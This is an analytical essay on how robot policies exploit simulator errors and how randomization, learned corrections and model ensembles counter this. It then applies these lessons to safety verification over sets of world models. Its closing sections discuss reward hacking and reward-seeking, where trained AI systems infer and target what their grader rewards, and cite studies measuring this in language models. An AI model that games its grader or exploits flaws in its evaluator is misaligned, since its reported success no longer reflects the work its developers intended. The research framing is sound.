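Tang and colleagues trained policies with both the cutoff and the weighting, with each alone, and with neither, then tested each version in 5,000 simulated trials. Policies trained with both inserted the peg in 85% to 88% of trials, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed in a success. The other three versions succeeded in less than 40% of trials, even when any amount of overlap was allowed. A policy that had learned to use the exploit should have done well under that lenient criterion, so the faulty contacts seem to have disrupted learning more than they provided a shortcut.

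On the real arm, the policies fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials. The team had varied only the positions of the parts and the sensor readings, and chose not to randomize the physics because they already knew the arm's dynamics well. On the arm, they tested only policies trained with the overlap check, so these trials don't show how much the check contributed.

The simulator also did not model friction in the arm's joints well. Normally each action sets the arm's target relative to its current position, so if friction absorbs a small push, the arm stays where it is. Tang and colleagues instead set each target relative to the previous target. If the arm got stuck, the target kept moving ahead until the motors pushed hard enough to overcome the friction. When the real arm was tested on reaching for a point, this method left an error of about 2 millimeters without any model of the friction.

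Overlap is easy to detect because the program stores the positions of both parts. A similar check could catch free energy by comparing the energy a simulated robot gains with the work its motors do. But each check detects only the fault it was written for.

### Fitting the randomization to real runs

When engineers can run the robot a few times, they don't have to guess the ranges. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution of simulators until the policy moves in simulation much as it does in reality:

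1. The program trains a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. The real robot runs the policy three times, while sensors record its joint angles and the position of the object.
3. The program runs the same policy in 9,600 simulators with different settings and measures how far each simulated run departs from the real ones.
4. It shifts the distribution toward the settings that gave the closest match, with a limit on the size of the shift. It repeats steps 3 and 4 several times with the same real runs.
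5. It starts again at step 1 with the new distribution.

In one task, an arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. The policy trained on the initial distribution missed the hole, but after two rounds the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In another, an arm had to open a drawer, but it pushed so hard on the handle with one finger that its gripper opened. After one round, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

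Starting with much wider ranges would have been a poor substitute. When Chebotar and colleagues varied the sizes of the peg, the hole and the rope widely, many of the simulated tasks became impossible because the peg was too big or the rope too short. In a simulated version of the drawer task, the policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position had a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, but not 10.

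SimOpt can adjust only the settings that the simulator has. If the simulator omits an effect, the fit may reproduce it by giving other settings the wrong values. Existing settings can also mask each other's errors, and the researchers noticed that extra damping in a joint could compensate for too much give. A simulator with two such errors may match the recorded movement and still mispredict a faster one.

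### Learning which simulated behavior to trust

Another option is to leave the simulator as it is and learn where it is inaccurate. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that their group tried three physics engines and had trouble with the reality gap in all of them. They describe the transferability approach, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux published in full in 2013. The real robot tries a few evolved behaviors, for example 20, and the program records how accurately the simulator predicted each result. A learned model then estimates this accuracy for new behaviors from features of the simulated movement. Evolution favors behaviors with both a high simulated score and a high estimated accuracy.

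On a four-legged robot, good behaviors evolved this way scored within 10% of their simulated result. The best behavior from simulation alone differed from its simulated result by more than 100%. Evolution has to select for the score as well as for a small difference, because a robot that stands still would also match its simulation.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue that learning a simulator's limits is easier than correcting it. Twenty trials may be enough to show that a simulator is wrong about leaping gaits, but not to show how a leaping robot really moves. Many exploits are also easy to recognize, such as when a simulated robot's joints come apart and send its body flying.

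The learned model can be wrong too, and evolution will favor behavior whose accuracy the model overestimates. Real trials during the search can catch some of these mistakes. In a related project, the group evolved thousands of gaits for an intact six-legged robot in simulation and then damaged the real robot. About a dozen real trials were enough to find a gait that worked well, although the simulator did not model the damage.

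Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also suggest that simulators could estimate their own reliability by running a behavior under many parameter values and measuring how much the scores vary. This would expose a gait that works at only one level of friction, but not an exploit that works at every setting.

### Learning a correction from the real robot

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, instead correct the simulator's response to each command. They first train a policy in randomized simulators to imitate a human movement, such as a jump. They run it on the real Unitree G1 and record the result with motion capture. Next, they place the simulated robot in a recorded state, give it the recorded command, and compare the following state with the real one. A second network, $\Delta$, learns to change the command so that the two match:

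$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator, $s_t$ the state and $a_t$ the command. The training also penalizes large corrections. The team then freezes the second network and trains the policy further in the corrected simulator.

Suppose the real leg motors are weaker than the simulated ones. The simulated robot completes a jump that the real robot can't, so the second network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated jump then falls short too, and the policy has to learn to jump with less power. On the real robot, the policy runs without the second network, because the real motors are already weak.

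Gao and colleagues tested the method in transfers from IsaacGym to two other simulators and to the real G1. It followed the intended movements more closely than domain randomization, system identification, or a network that corrected the predicted state directly. Unlike SimOpt, it doesn't need a list of the parameters that may be wrong. But it can represent an error only if a different command could have produced the same effect, so it could not reproduce a strong gust of wind if no motor command would move the robot in the same way.

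### Random torques in place of measurements

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* also changes what happens at the joints, but it draws the changes at random and needs no recordings. The method rests on the observation that a changed parameter has the same effect as an added torque. If the inertia is $M + \tilde M$ instead of $M$, the equation of motion becomes

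$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{T} f - \tilde M \dot v$$

so the change acts like an extra torque of $-\tilde M \dot v$ in the original simulator. Changes in friction or motor strength also amount to extra torques.

Each simulator parameter can produce only torques of a certain form. Varying the inertia, for example, always gives a torque that depends on acceleration. Many simulators have no parameter for the uneven pull of a motor's magnets at different angles, or for the way friction changes as a joint starts to move. Randomization covers such an effect only if some combination of the available parameters produces the same torque.

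The method therefore generates extra torques with a small neural network, which is given random weights at the start of each episode. During the episode, the network computes a torque for each leg joint from the robot's current state, up to a fixed limit. Because the torque depends on the state, it can resemble the effect of a sticky joint or a soft floor, which ordinary random noise cannot do.

The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a 1.8-meter, 100-kilogram humanoid. The method's policies handled unfamiliar friction, rough ground and altered dynamics better than policies from existing methods, and they walked on the real robot without further training. This is evidence that randomization can cover some unidentified structural errors.

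The extra torques don't correct a consistent error in the simulator, because for any given state the random network is as likely to produce a torque as its opposite. The simulators therefore stay centered on the engine's own physics. If the real motors are always weaker than the engine's, the policy still practices with motors stronger than the engine's as often as with weaker ones. The correction in *ASAP* would instead move the whole simulator toward the real robot. To defend against exploits, the torques must also be strong enough to outweigh the reward from an exploit, as an adversary's pushes must be.

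### Measurements or guesses

Adding more simulators of the same kind cannot reduce an error that they all share, but correcting them with real measurements can. The correction is reliable only for movements similar to the recorded ones. As training continues in a corrected simulator, the optimizer can move toward behavior for which the correction is wrong and exploit that error.

Hwangbo and colleagues found that their motor network's average error rose from 0.74 newton-meters on held-back recordings to 0.97 when the trained policies controlled the robot. The ideal motor model's error also rose, from 3.55 to 5.74, so the policies' movements were probably just harder to predict. They also found that recordings with too narrow a range of frequencies produced a motor model that made the simulated robot oscillate. SimOpt reduces the risk that recordings miss the movements a policy makes by recording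 the latest policy in every round, but each round takes more time on the robot.

Some measurements are also hard to get. Many robots have no torque sensors, and *ASAP* requires motion capture. A policy has to work reasonably well before anyone can record it without damaging the robot, and few teams will repeatedly crash an expensive humanoid to collect data on falls.

Randomization avoids these drawbacks, but it depends on designers anticipating which parts of the simulator might be wrong. Tan and colleagues, for example, varied friction but left Bullet's other contact settings at their defaults. If one of those defaults had made an exploit possible, every simulator in the set would have allowed it.

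Correction and randomization work well together because correction can reduce the largest known error and randomization can make the policy less sensitive to what remains. Hwangbo and colleagues combined a learned motor model with varied masses, and their policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use. During that time, the team changed the robot's equipment, adding about 2 kilograms, and installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. The motor network had no data from the new spring, so the policies evidently did not depend on the network's exact predictions.

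## Does the method work when the simulators are learned from data?

Training a policy on several learned simulators makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. But engineers usually fit all the simulators to the same recordings, so none of them can learn about events missing from those recordings. Adding more simulators doesn't fix this, but collecting new data can.

### Where a learned simulator is wrong

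A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state, or the next camera image, from recent states and actions. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match recordings, so nobody writes rules for motion or contact. To simulate a whole episode, the program feeds each prediction back in as input for the next, so small errors can grow.

An engineer can find and correct a faulty contact rule in a hand-written engine, but a learned simulator has no such rule to correct. It is accurate mainly in situations like those in its training data. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) explains why the usual safeguards against overfitting don't solve this. A test on held-back recordings shows that the network predicts well in situations like the recorded ones, but policy training then steers toward situations where data are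 scarce and the model errs in the policy's favor.

For example, suppose all the recordings show a robot walking at up to 1 meter per second. The network may pass every test at those speeds and still wrongly predict that a stronger push would make the robot run at 4 meters per second. A policy rewarded for speed will then learn to push harder.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

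$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

If policies may change over time in any way, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the order of their real-world returns or, trivially, all policies earn the same return. A similar result holds for large sets of policies that don't change over time. But a model counts as exploitable if it misranks even one pair of policies, so the theorem doesn't show that an optimizer will find such a pair or that the mistake will greatly reduce the real-world return.

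### A policy that stopped monsters from firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In this level of Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

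1. A program played 10,000 games with random actions and recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, with memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a policy that survived as long as possible in the second network's predictions. The policy had only 1,088 weights.
5. The researchers ran the policy in the real game.

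In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Dharna and colleagues write that a learned model's blind spots in effect become new laws of physics for the policy. The policy also received the second network's memory as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, which makes it easier to find ways to manipulate the game.

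Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The second network assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how often the program draws the unlikely ones. The program usually does this by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. A temperature of 1 leaves this unchanged, 1.15 raises it to about 13%, and 0.1 lowers it to about one in 3.5 billion. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable.

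| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies were almost perfect in the learned game and no better than random actions in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the policy did, so dodging earned no extra reward. The best real score came at 1.15. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard to learn from and the real score fell by almost a third, although the policy played more consistently. The table doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

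The score in the learned game fell with every increase in temperature, so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

Raising the temperature is a form of randomization, but it only varies outcomes to which a single model already assigns some probability. It worked in Doom because the network had learned that monsters fire from recordings that contained plenty of fireballs, and a higher temperature made them fire often enough that the policy had to dodge. If the recordings had contained no fireballs, raising the temperature could not have taught the policy to dodge them.

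### Training on an ensemble of learned models

Kurutach and colleagues' method, ME-TRPO, comes closer to ordinary domain randomization because it trains one policy on several learned models:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program fits several networks to all the stored data. The networks differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
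3. The policy practices in imagined episodes. At every step, the program picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state.
4. After every five updates, the program tests the policy in each network separately. Once the policy stops improving in at least 70% of them, the program soon ends the practice and returns to step 1.

The "real environment" was a simulation of six standard MuJoCo tasks. When the researchers used a single network on a swimming task, the policy's predicted return rose during practice while its real return fell. Real performance kept improving as they moved from one network to ensembles of 5, 10 and 20. The gain was clearest for a two-legged runner and a four-legged robot, whose movements are harder to predict. The full method matched ordinary reinforcement learning with about a hundredth of the data.

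How the program combined the networks also mattered. Domain randomization normally keeps one simulator for a whole episode, but in tests with five networks, the policy could still overfit to one or more of them. Picking a new network at every step was the most reliable method. As with random switching between engines, an exploit that needs many consecutive steps in the same faulty network then rarely works. Using the average or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and the runner's performance fell late in training. A single combined prediction doesn't show where the networks disagree, so the policy can come to rely on a definite but wrong prediction.

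Picking a network at random at every step turns the ensemble into a single model with random outcomes, so the theorem about exploitable models applies to it too. A larger ensemble can make misranked policies rarer or less harmful, but it can't rule them out.

Part of ME-TRPO's success comes from returning to the real environment. If a policy exploits an error in the networks, the next round of real data records what actually happens, and the networks can learn from it. Kurutach and colleagues also tried using the policy's real performance to decide when to stop each round of practice, but this did worse than the test in step 4 because the policy became too cautious to explore and the networks learned less. Since ME-TRPO keeps collecting real data, its results don't show how well an ensemble protects a policy that gets no further real data.

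### A recording without falls

The networks in an ensemble may start from different weights, but they learn from the same data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows what can happen when those data lack an important event. It examines the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the movements of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from its last 32 states and commands. The developers had released a trained model and a 200-second recording of simulated trotting, in which the robot never fell.

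Singh rebuilt the network, trained new simulators on the recording and trained policies inside them. Singh had also built a physics simulation of the robot by hand in MuJoCo, and then ran the policies in it.

| Policy trained in | Return in the learned simulator | Episodes with a fall in the physics simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' released model | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt simulator 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
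| Rebuilt simulator 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt simulator 3 | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies that fell every time had the highest imagined returns. In the rebuilt single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, yet the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true history leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved away from the recorded data, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of the developers' own policy.

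All three rebuilt simulators failed in the same way, because no network can learn from this recording what a fall looks like, whatever its initial weights. A policy trained on all three at once would probably have encountered hardly any falls either, although Singh did not test this. Missing training data are therefore a source of shared error.

Singh did test a related defense from a follow-up to the Robotic World Model. This version has five output heads that each make a prediction, and it subtracts their disagreement from the reward to keep the policy near familiar situations. Singh trained such a simulator on the same recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. This simulator made the opposite error, predicting a fall in every imagined episode by about the 17th step. A network trained without examples of falls can predict too many or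 too few of them.

Disagreement between the heads also underestimates how wrong they are. In the released model, it was good at ranking predictions by accuracy, but after 100 steps the true outcome lay within the predicted margin only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated margin. One reason is that the heads share most of their network. Five separate networks were about twice as well calibrated but still far too confident, perhaps partly because they had learned from the same data.

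More data did not solve the problem in Singh's experiments. Singh generated 6 million state changes in the physics simulation, including noisy and random movements, and trained new simulators on them. The best of these predicted the physics more accurately than the released model up to 100 steps ahead. But the developers' policy, which walks well in the physics simulation and never fell inside the released model, fell in 39% of episodes inside this new simulator. In a version with less training, a new policy learned to end each episode at once, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Singh traced part of this failure to mistakes in scaling and training the new simulators, so it is weak evidence against using broader data.

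The audit is also limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground, and it includes no hardware tests. The first rebuilt simulators learned from about 8,000 state changes, or 0.13% of the number the developers report using. The audit shows that a gap in the data can cause this failure, but not how common the failure is in simulators trained on far more data.

### Video models trained on successful demonstrations

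Many recent projects train robot arms in video models, which predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. Engineers often train these models on human demonstrations, most of which succeed, so the training data includes few examples of dropped or missed objects.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four released models from two families with different designs. All four tended to predict success for actions that actually fail, so a different network design evidently isn't enough to make two models' errors independent. On one set of simulated tasks, a model gave 79% of 484 failed attempts a predicted value above 0.5, on a scale where failures should score 0. It ranked successes above failures no better than chance. On a set of longer tasks, the same type of model made the opposite mistake and rated almost every success as a failure.

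Xu and colleagues partly corrected the models with new data. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, then ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. On the first set of tasks, training on the results lowered the share of failures rated above 0.5 to 30%, though the model also misjudged more successes (38% instead of 31%). On a real arm, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%. Altered demonstrations, which show how a different action from the same starting point changes the result, improved the model much more than the same number of ordinary failures by a policy.

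Models can also predict the right number of failures but at the wrong stages of a task. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that all of them, including the one that best predicted the policies' success rates, were poor at predicting the stage at which different policies fail.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, measured how this blind spot affects a policy's performance on a real robot. They had a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours, mostly unsupervised, which produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. Reinforcement learning in a video model trained on this play raised a policy's real success rate by up to 65%. In a model trained on demonstrations, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy began to exploit failures that the model did not simulate, and its real success rate fell.

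More varied data did not always help. The model trained on data from people handling the objects freely, instead of demonstrating tasks, was the worst at predicting how well policies would do. Yin and colleagues suggest that this handling was too unlike what the policies do.

Other projects limit how far a policy can exploit a video model. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *WoVR* a model that predicted successful grasps where the real robot failed. They added noise to the model's input images during training, which made it less sensitive to its own errors. They also started many generated episodes close to difficult moments, so errors had less time to build up. Halfway through, they collected new data with the improved policy and refitted the model. On four sets of simulated tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method with the same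 amount of data. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalizes parts of generated episodes that appear badly wrong.

All of these projects train each policy in one video model at a time. They leave open whether training in several would work better. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the benefit would be small if all the models learned from successful demonstrations.

### Training the model against exploitation

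Engineers can search for the model errors that hurt the policy most, instead of training several models and hoping that their errors differ. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while training the policy. It adjusts the policy to raise its return and changes the learned model, within set limits, to lower that return. This is a worst-case objective applied to a learned simulator. The method outperformed earlier ones on 12 noisy MuJoCo tasks and three tasks based on controlling a fusion reactor. But it protects only against errors within the limits, and engineers have to set those limits without knowing how wrong the model is where it has no data.

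Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use an opponent to improve the model itself. If $V_\pi(M)$ is a policy's return in the real world and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ its return in the learned simulator, training aims at

$$\min_{\hat M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

One side of the method searches for the policy whose return the simulator misjudges most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. Dann and colleagues prove that this search can be treated as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error. The program then collects real data in the situations that policy reaches. This focuses training on situations a policy could exploit, instead of treating all recorded situations alike as ordinary training does.

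In a controlled two-dimensional test, the method cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible real performance. Because the method gathers new data, it can reduce errors shared by a whole ensemble. But on a physical robot, it would have to gather those data by running policies chosen because the simulator predicts them badly, including some that make the robot fall.

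## What does this record suggest for planning over sets of world models?

The robotics record supports checking plans against several world models instead of one, but it offers little assurance when the first serious failure can't be undone. Policies have worked on real robots even though none of the simulators they were trained in was correct. But the engineers could watch a robot fall, repair the simulator and try again, which may not be possible when an AI system runs a power grid or designs a drug trial.

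### Proposals that use sets of world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes systems that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification. This guarantee can be a mathematical proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

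Because any one model may be wrong, engineers can supply several. If they can judge how probable each model is, the verifier can weight the models accordingly. If they have no basis for such probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), the verifier has to check the system against every model. The paper suggests this second approach for human behavior, which may be too complex to predict with a model that people can understand. The model would instead allow a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case.

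Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, proposes learning the set from data. A neural network would generate theories about how the world works, each about as often as the data make it probable. Bengio has also proposed using such theories to limit harm. Before each action $a$, the system would search for a theory $T$ that fits the data reasonably well and predicts harm. It would allow the action only if

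$$\max_{T\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm}\mid a, T) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% given the data, and predict a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance, respectively, that a plan will cause harm. The weighted average is 0.77%, so a planner that accepts an average risk of up to 1% would go ahead. Bengio's rule would block the plan as long as the second theory counts as plausible. But if all three theories omit the effect that causes the harm, each may predict only a 0.1% chance, and both rules would allow the plan. A proof that Bengio's rule limits harm therefore has to assume a form of realizability.

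Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this area since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped the planned machine-learning work because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help.

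Nora Ammann, the programme's director, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million meant for machine learning went instead to tools that let AI agents write and check formal models, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027 and still aims for a modeling language that can express uncertainty both with and without probabilities.

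Neither proposal bases its case for sets of models on robotics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions domain randomization as a way to test systems. It places randomized tests at level 3 on its scale of verification methods, which runs from 0 to 10, with strong guarantees starting at level 8. Ammann's thesis doesn't discuss transfer from simulators to robots. The comparison with robot training is therefore an analogy, and its value depends on how similar the two problems are.

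### What carries over from robotics

A set of models can be useful even if every model in it is wrong about something. Peng and colleagues' robot arm pushed a puck with a packet of chips underneath, and OpenAI's robot hand turned a block although its simulator did not model the hand's tendons. A planner that checks every model has a further advantage because it can reject a plan if even one model predicts danger.

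*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if two redundant safety components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. Similarly, if four models each overlook 10% of dangers independently, all four will overlook only one danger in 10,000. But if all four overlook the same 2% of dangers for a common reason, such as a gap in their data, the set will miss at least 200 times as many.

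Planning over a set of models should also remove the benefit of exploiting quirks found in only one of them. Suppose a bug in one model of an electricity grid lets batteries deliver more energy than they have stored. A plan that uses the bug will look cheap in that model and cause blackouts in the others. A rule that requires acceptable results in every model will reject the plan, but a rule that averages results across models may not.

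The safety specification provides another defense. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reward for going further. If a planner has to keep the lights on, exploiting a simulator error for free energy doesn't raise its safety score once the lights are on. This resembles limiting the reward in robot training, which kept one spectacular success from outweighing many failures. The defense doesn't help if the planner can't meet the specification without the exploit.

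A set of models can also cover the real world without containing an exact copy of it. Suppose a model lets friction take any value from 0.3 to 1.4 at every step. If a verifier proves that a robot stays upright for every such sequence, the proof covers a real floor that is dusty in one place and wet in another, even though nobody modeled that floor. This approach doesn't require any one simulator to match the world, but it still assumes that friction stays within the range and that the model omits nothing else that matters. A wider range makes the first assumption safer, but the verifier can then approve fewer plans.

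### When the first serious failure is permanent

Most successful robot policies maximized an average, which allows rare failures in exchange for better performance the rest of the time. This makes sense when a failure can be undone, for example by picking the robot up. Suppose a plan gains 10 in 99 of 100 equally likely models and loses 500 in the last. Its average is 4.9, so it is better than doing nothing, which scores 0. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the average falls to −0.1 and doing nothing is better. For a permanent disaster, the decision therefore depends on the size of the loss and the probability of the model that predicts it, both of which are hard to estimate.

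Worst-case planning doesn't need that probability, but it can block every plan, because a large enough set will contain a model in which any action, even doing nothing, ends badly. Ammann's thesis suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If a storm would cut the power whatever the grid controller did, the controller's plan would not count as harmful for failing to prevent the outage. Boeing's walking gaits, which had to complete their runs in every engine, give some support to strict objectives, but eight gaits on one small robot are little evidence about a planner with far more options.

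Robotics also succeeded partly because teams could run repeated trials on hardware, which may not be possible in high-stakes planning. Teams often revised their simulators after watching policies fail, but a planner can learn this way only from mistakes it can still correct. For example, a system that plans drug trials can lower the dose after mild side effects, but it can't undo a death. Lowering the dose may not prevent a death either, if the cause is different from that of the mild side effects.

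The failure rates that roboticists tolerate are also much too high for this kind of planning. The Rubik's Cube hand completed two of ten full scrambles, which was impressive for a laboratory demonstration. But if a planner will make 1,000 decisions and people accept a 1% chance of even one permanent failure, each decision can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. By the formula for held-out tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, while most experiments on real robots have fewer than a hundred trials.

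Guarantees based on a model face the same arithmetic. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if a model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that it proves safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 steps, an $\epsilon$ of one in 100,000 gives 99%, while one in 1,000 gives 37%. The formula is useful if engineers know $\epsilon$. They can estimate it for errors that show up in tests, but the estimate omits structural errors that nobody has noticed.

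Roboticists can list most of what they are unsure about, such as masses, friction, delays and motor strength. Software seems easier still, because a program's instructions are known exactly, and this may make cybersecurity a sensible first application for ARIA. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighboring row. A correct proof about the software can miss this because its model assumes memory works perfectly. If every model in a set describes only software, they all share this error.

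People, unlike a floor, also change their behavior in response to a planner. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without intervention. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the earlier miles would then be weak evidence of how the car performs in the new conditions. Models fitted to traffic from before the cars arrived would all lack this reaction, however different their equations were. The racing drones had a similar weakness when they trained against only a few opponents, and a larger pool reduced it. To model human reactions, somebody would have to imagine the possible changes or observe them as they begin.

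The paper concludes that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even if traffic doesn't change, a million miles supports that figure with only about 63% confidence, assuming failures are independent. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This counts against the claim that nobody could ever build such models, but it doesn't show that people will have models they can inspect before they need them. A system can also predict whether its plan will succeed without predicting the side effects that a safety check has to cover.

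### What varied training selects for

Training in varied environments removes behavior that earns reward in only one of them, and so favors behavior that earns reward in all of them. For an AI system trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks, one strategy that could earn reward on every task is what researchers call reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

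*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Simulated creatures that twitched to gain free energy were reward-hacking, but they had no concept of reward to seek. A reward-seeking system may behave exactly as intended. In one example, a model sees that it could cheat on a programming task, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and decides not to.

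*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on how reinforcement learning spreads patterns of reasoning, models the process mathematically. In each environment, the system reasons about reward with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. If $x$ is its expected reward in the first case and $y$ in the second, its overall expected reward is

$$R = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as $x$ exceeds $y$. It also improves both kinds of skill, and each improves faster the more often the system uses it. Either can eventually earn the full reward, so reward-seeking takes over only if it becomes common before the task-specific skill catches up.

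Adding environments can determine whether an agent learns reward-seeking or task-specific skills first. In the model, practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reward-seeking carries over well and task-specific skills hardly at all, adding environments speeds up only the learning of reward-seeking.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.1%, and reward-seeking earns 0.2 more than the task-specific skill until that skill catches up after 10 units of time. With the skills fixed until then, the standard equation for competition between two strategies is

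$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(x-y)$$

In one environment, $p$ rises to only 0.7% before the advantage disappears. With ten environments, if half of each one's effect carries over to each of the others, the growth rate is 5.5 times as high and $p$ reaches 98%.

In *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with varied environments gave a similar pattern, under the assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average at the start and carries over at least as well as direct skills.

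The result depends on those assumptions, which the post doesn't test on a real training run. It also assumes that improving at a task directly doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, an assumption the post calls unrealistic. A comment on the post points out that arithmetic also helps in many environments, so varied training can favor ordinary general skills for the same reason it favors reward-seeking.

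*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

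Direct evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both studies compared less training with more, so neither tests the prediction about variety. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

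### From varied training to a search for plans

Training a policy in many world models could reward it for reasoning about the program that scores it. The models may differ in every detail of their physics, but the same program usually scores the policy in all of them, so this reasoning would raise its score in every model, much like exploiting a shared error. Using several different scoring programs might not help, because a policy that can infer what each one rewards would do well under all of them.

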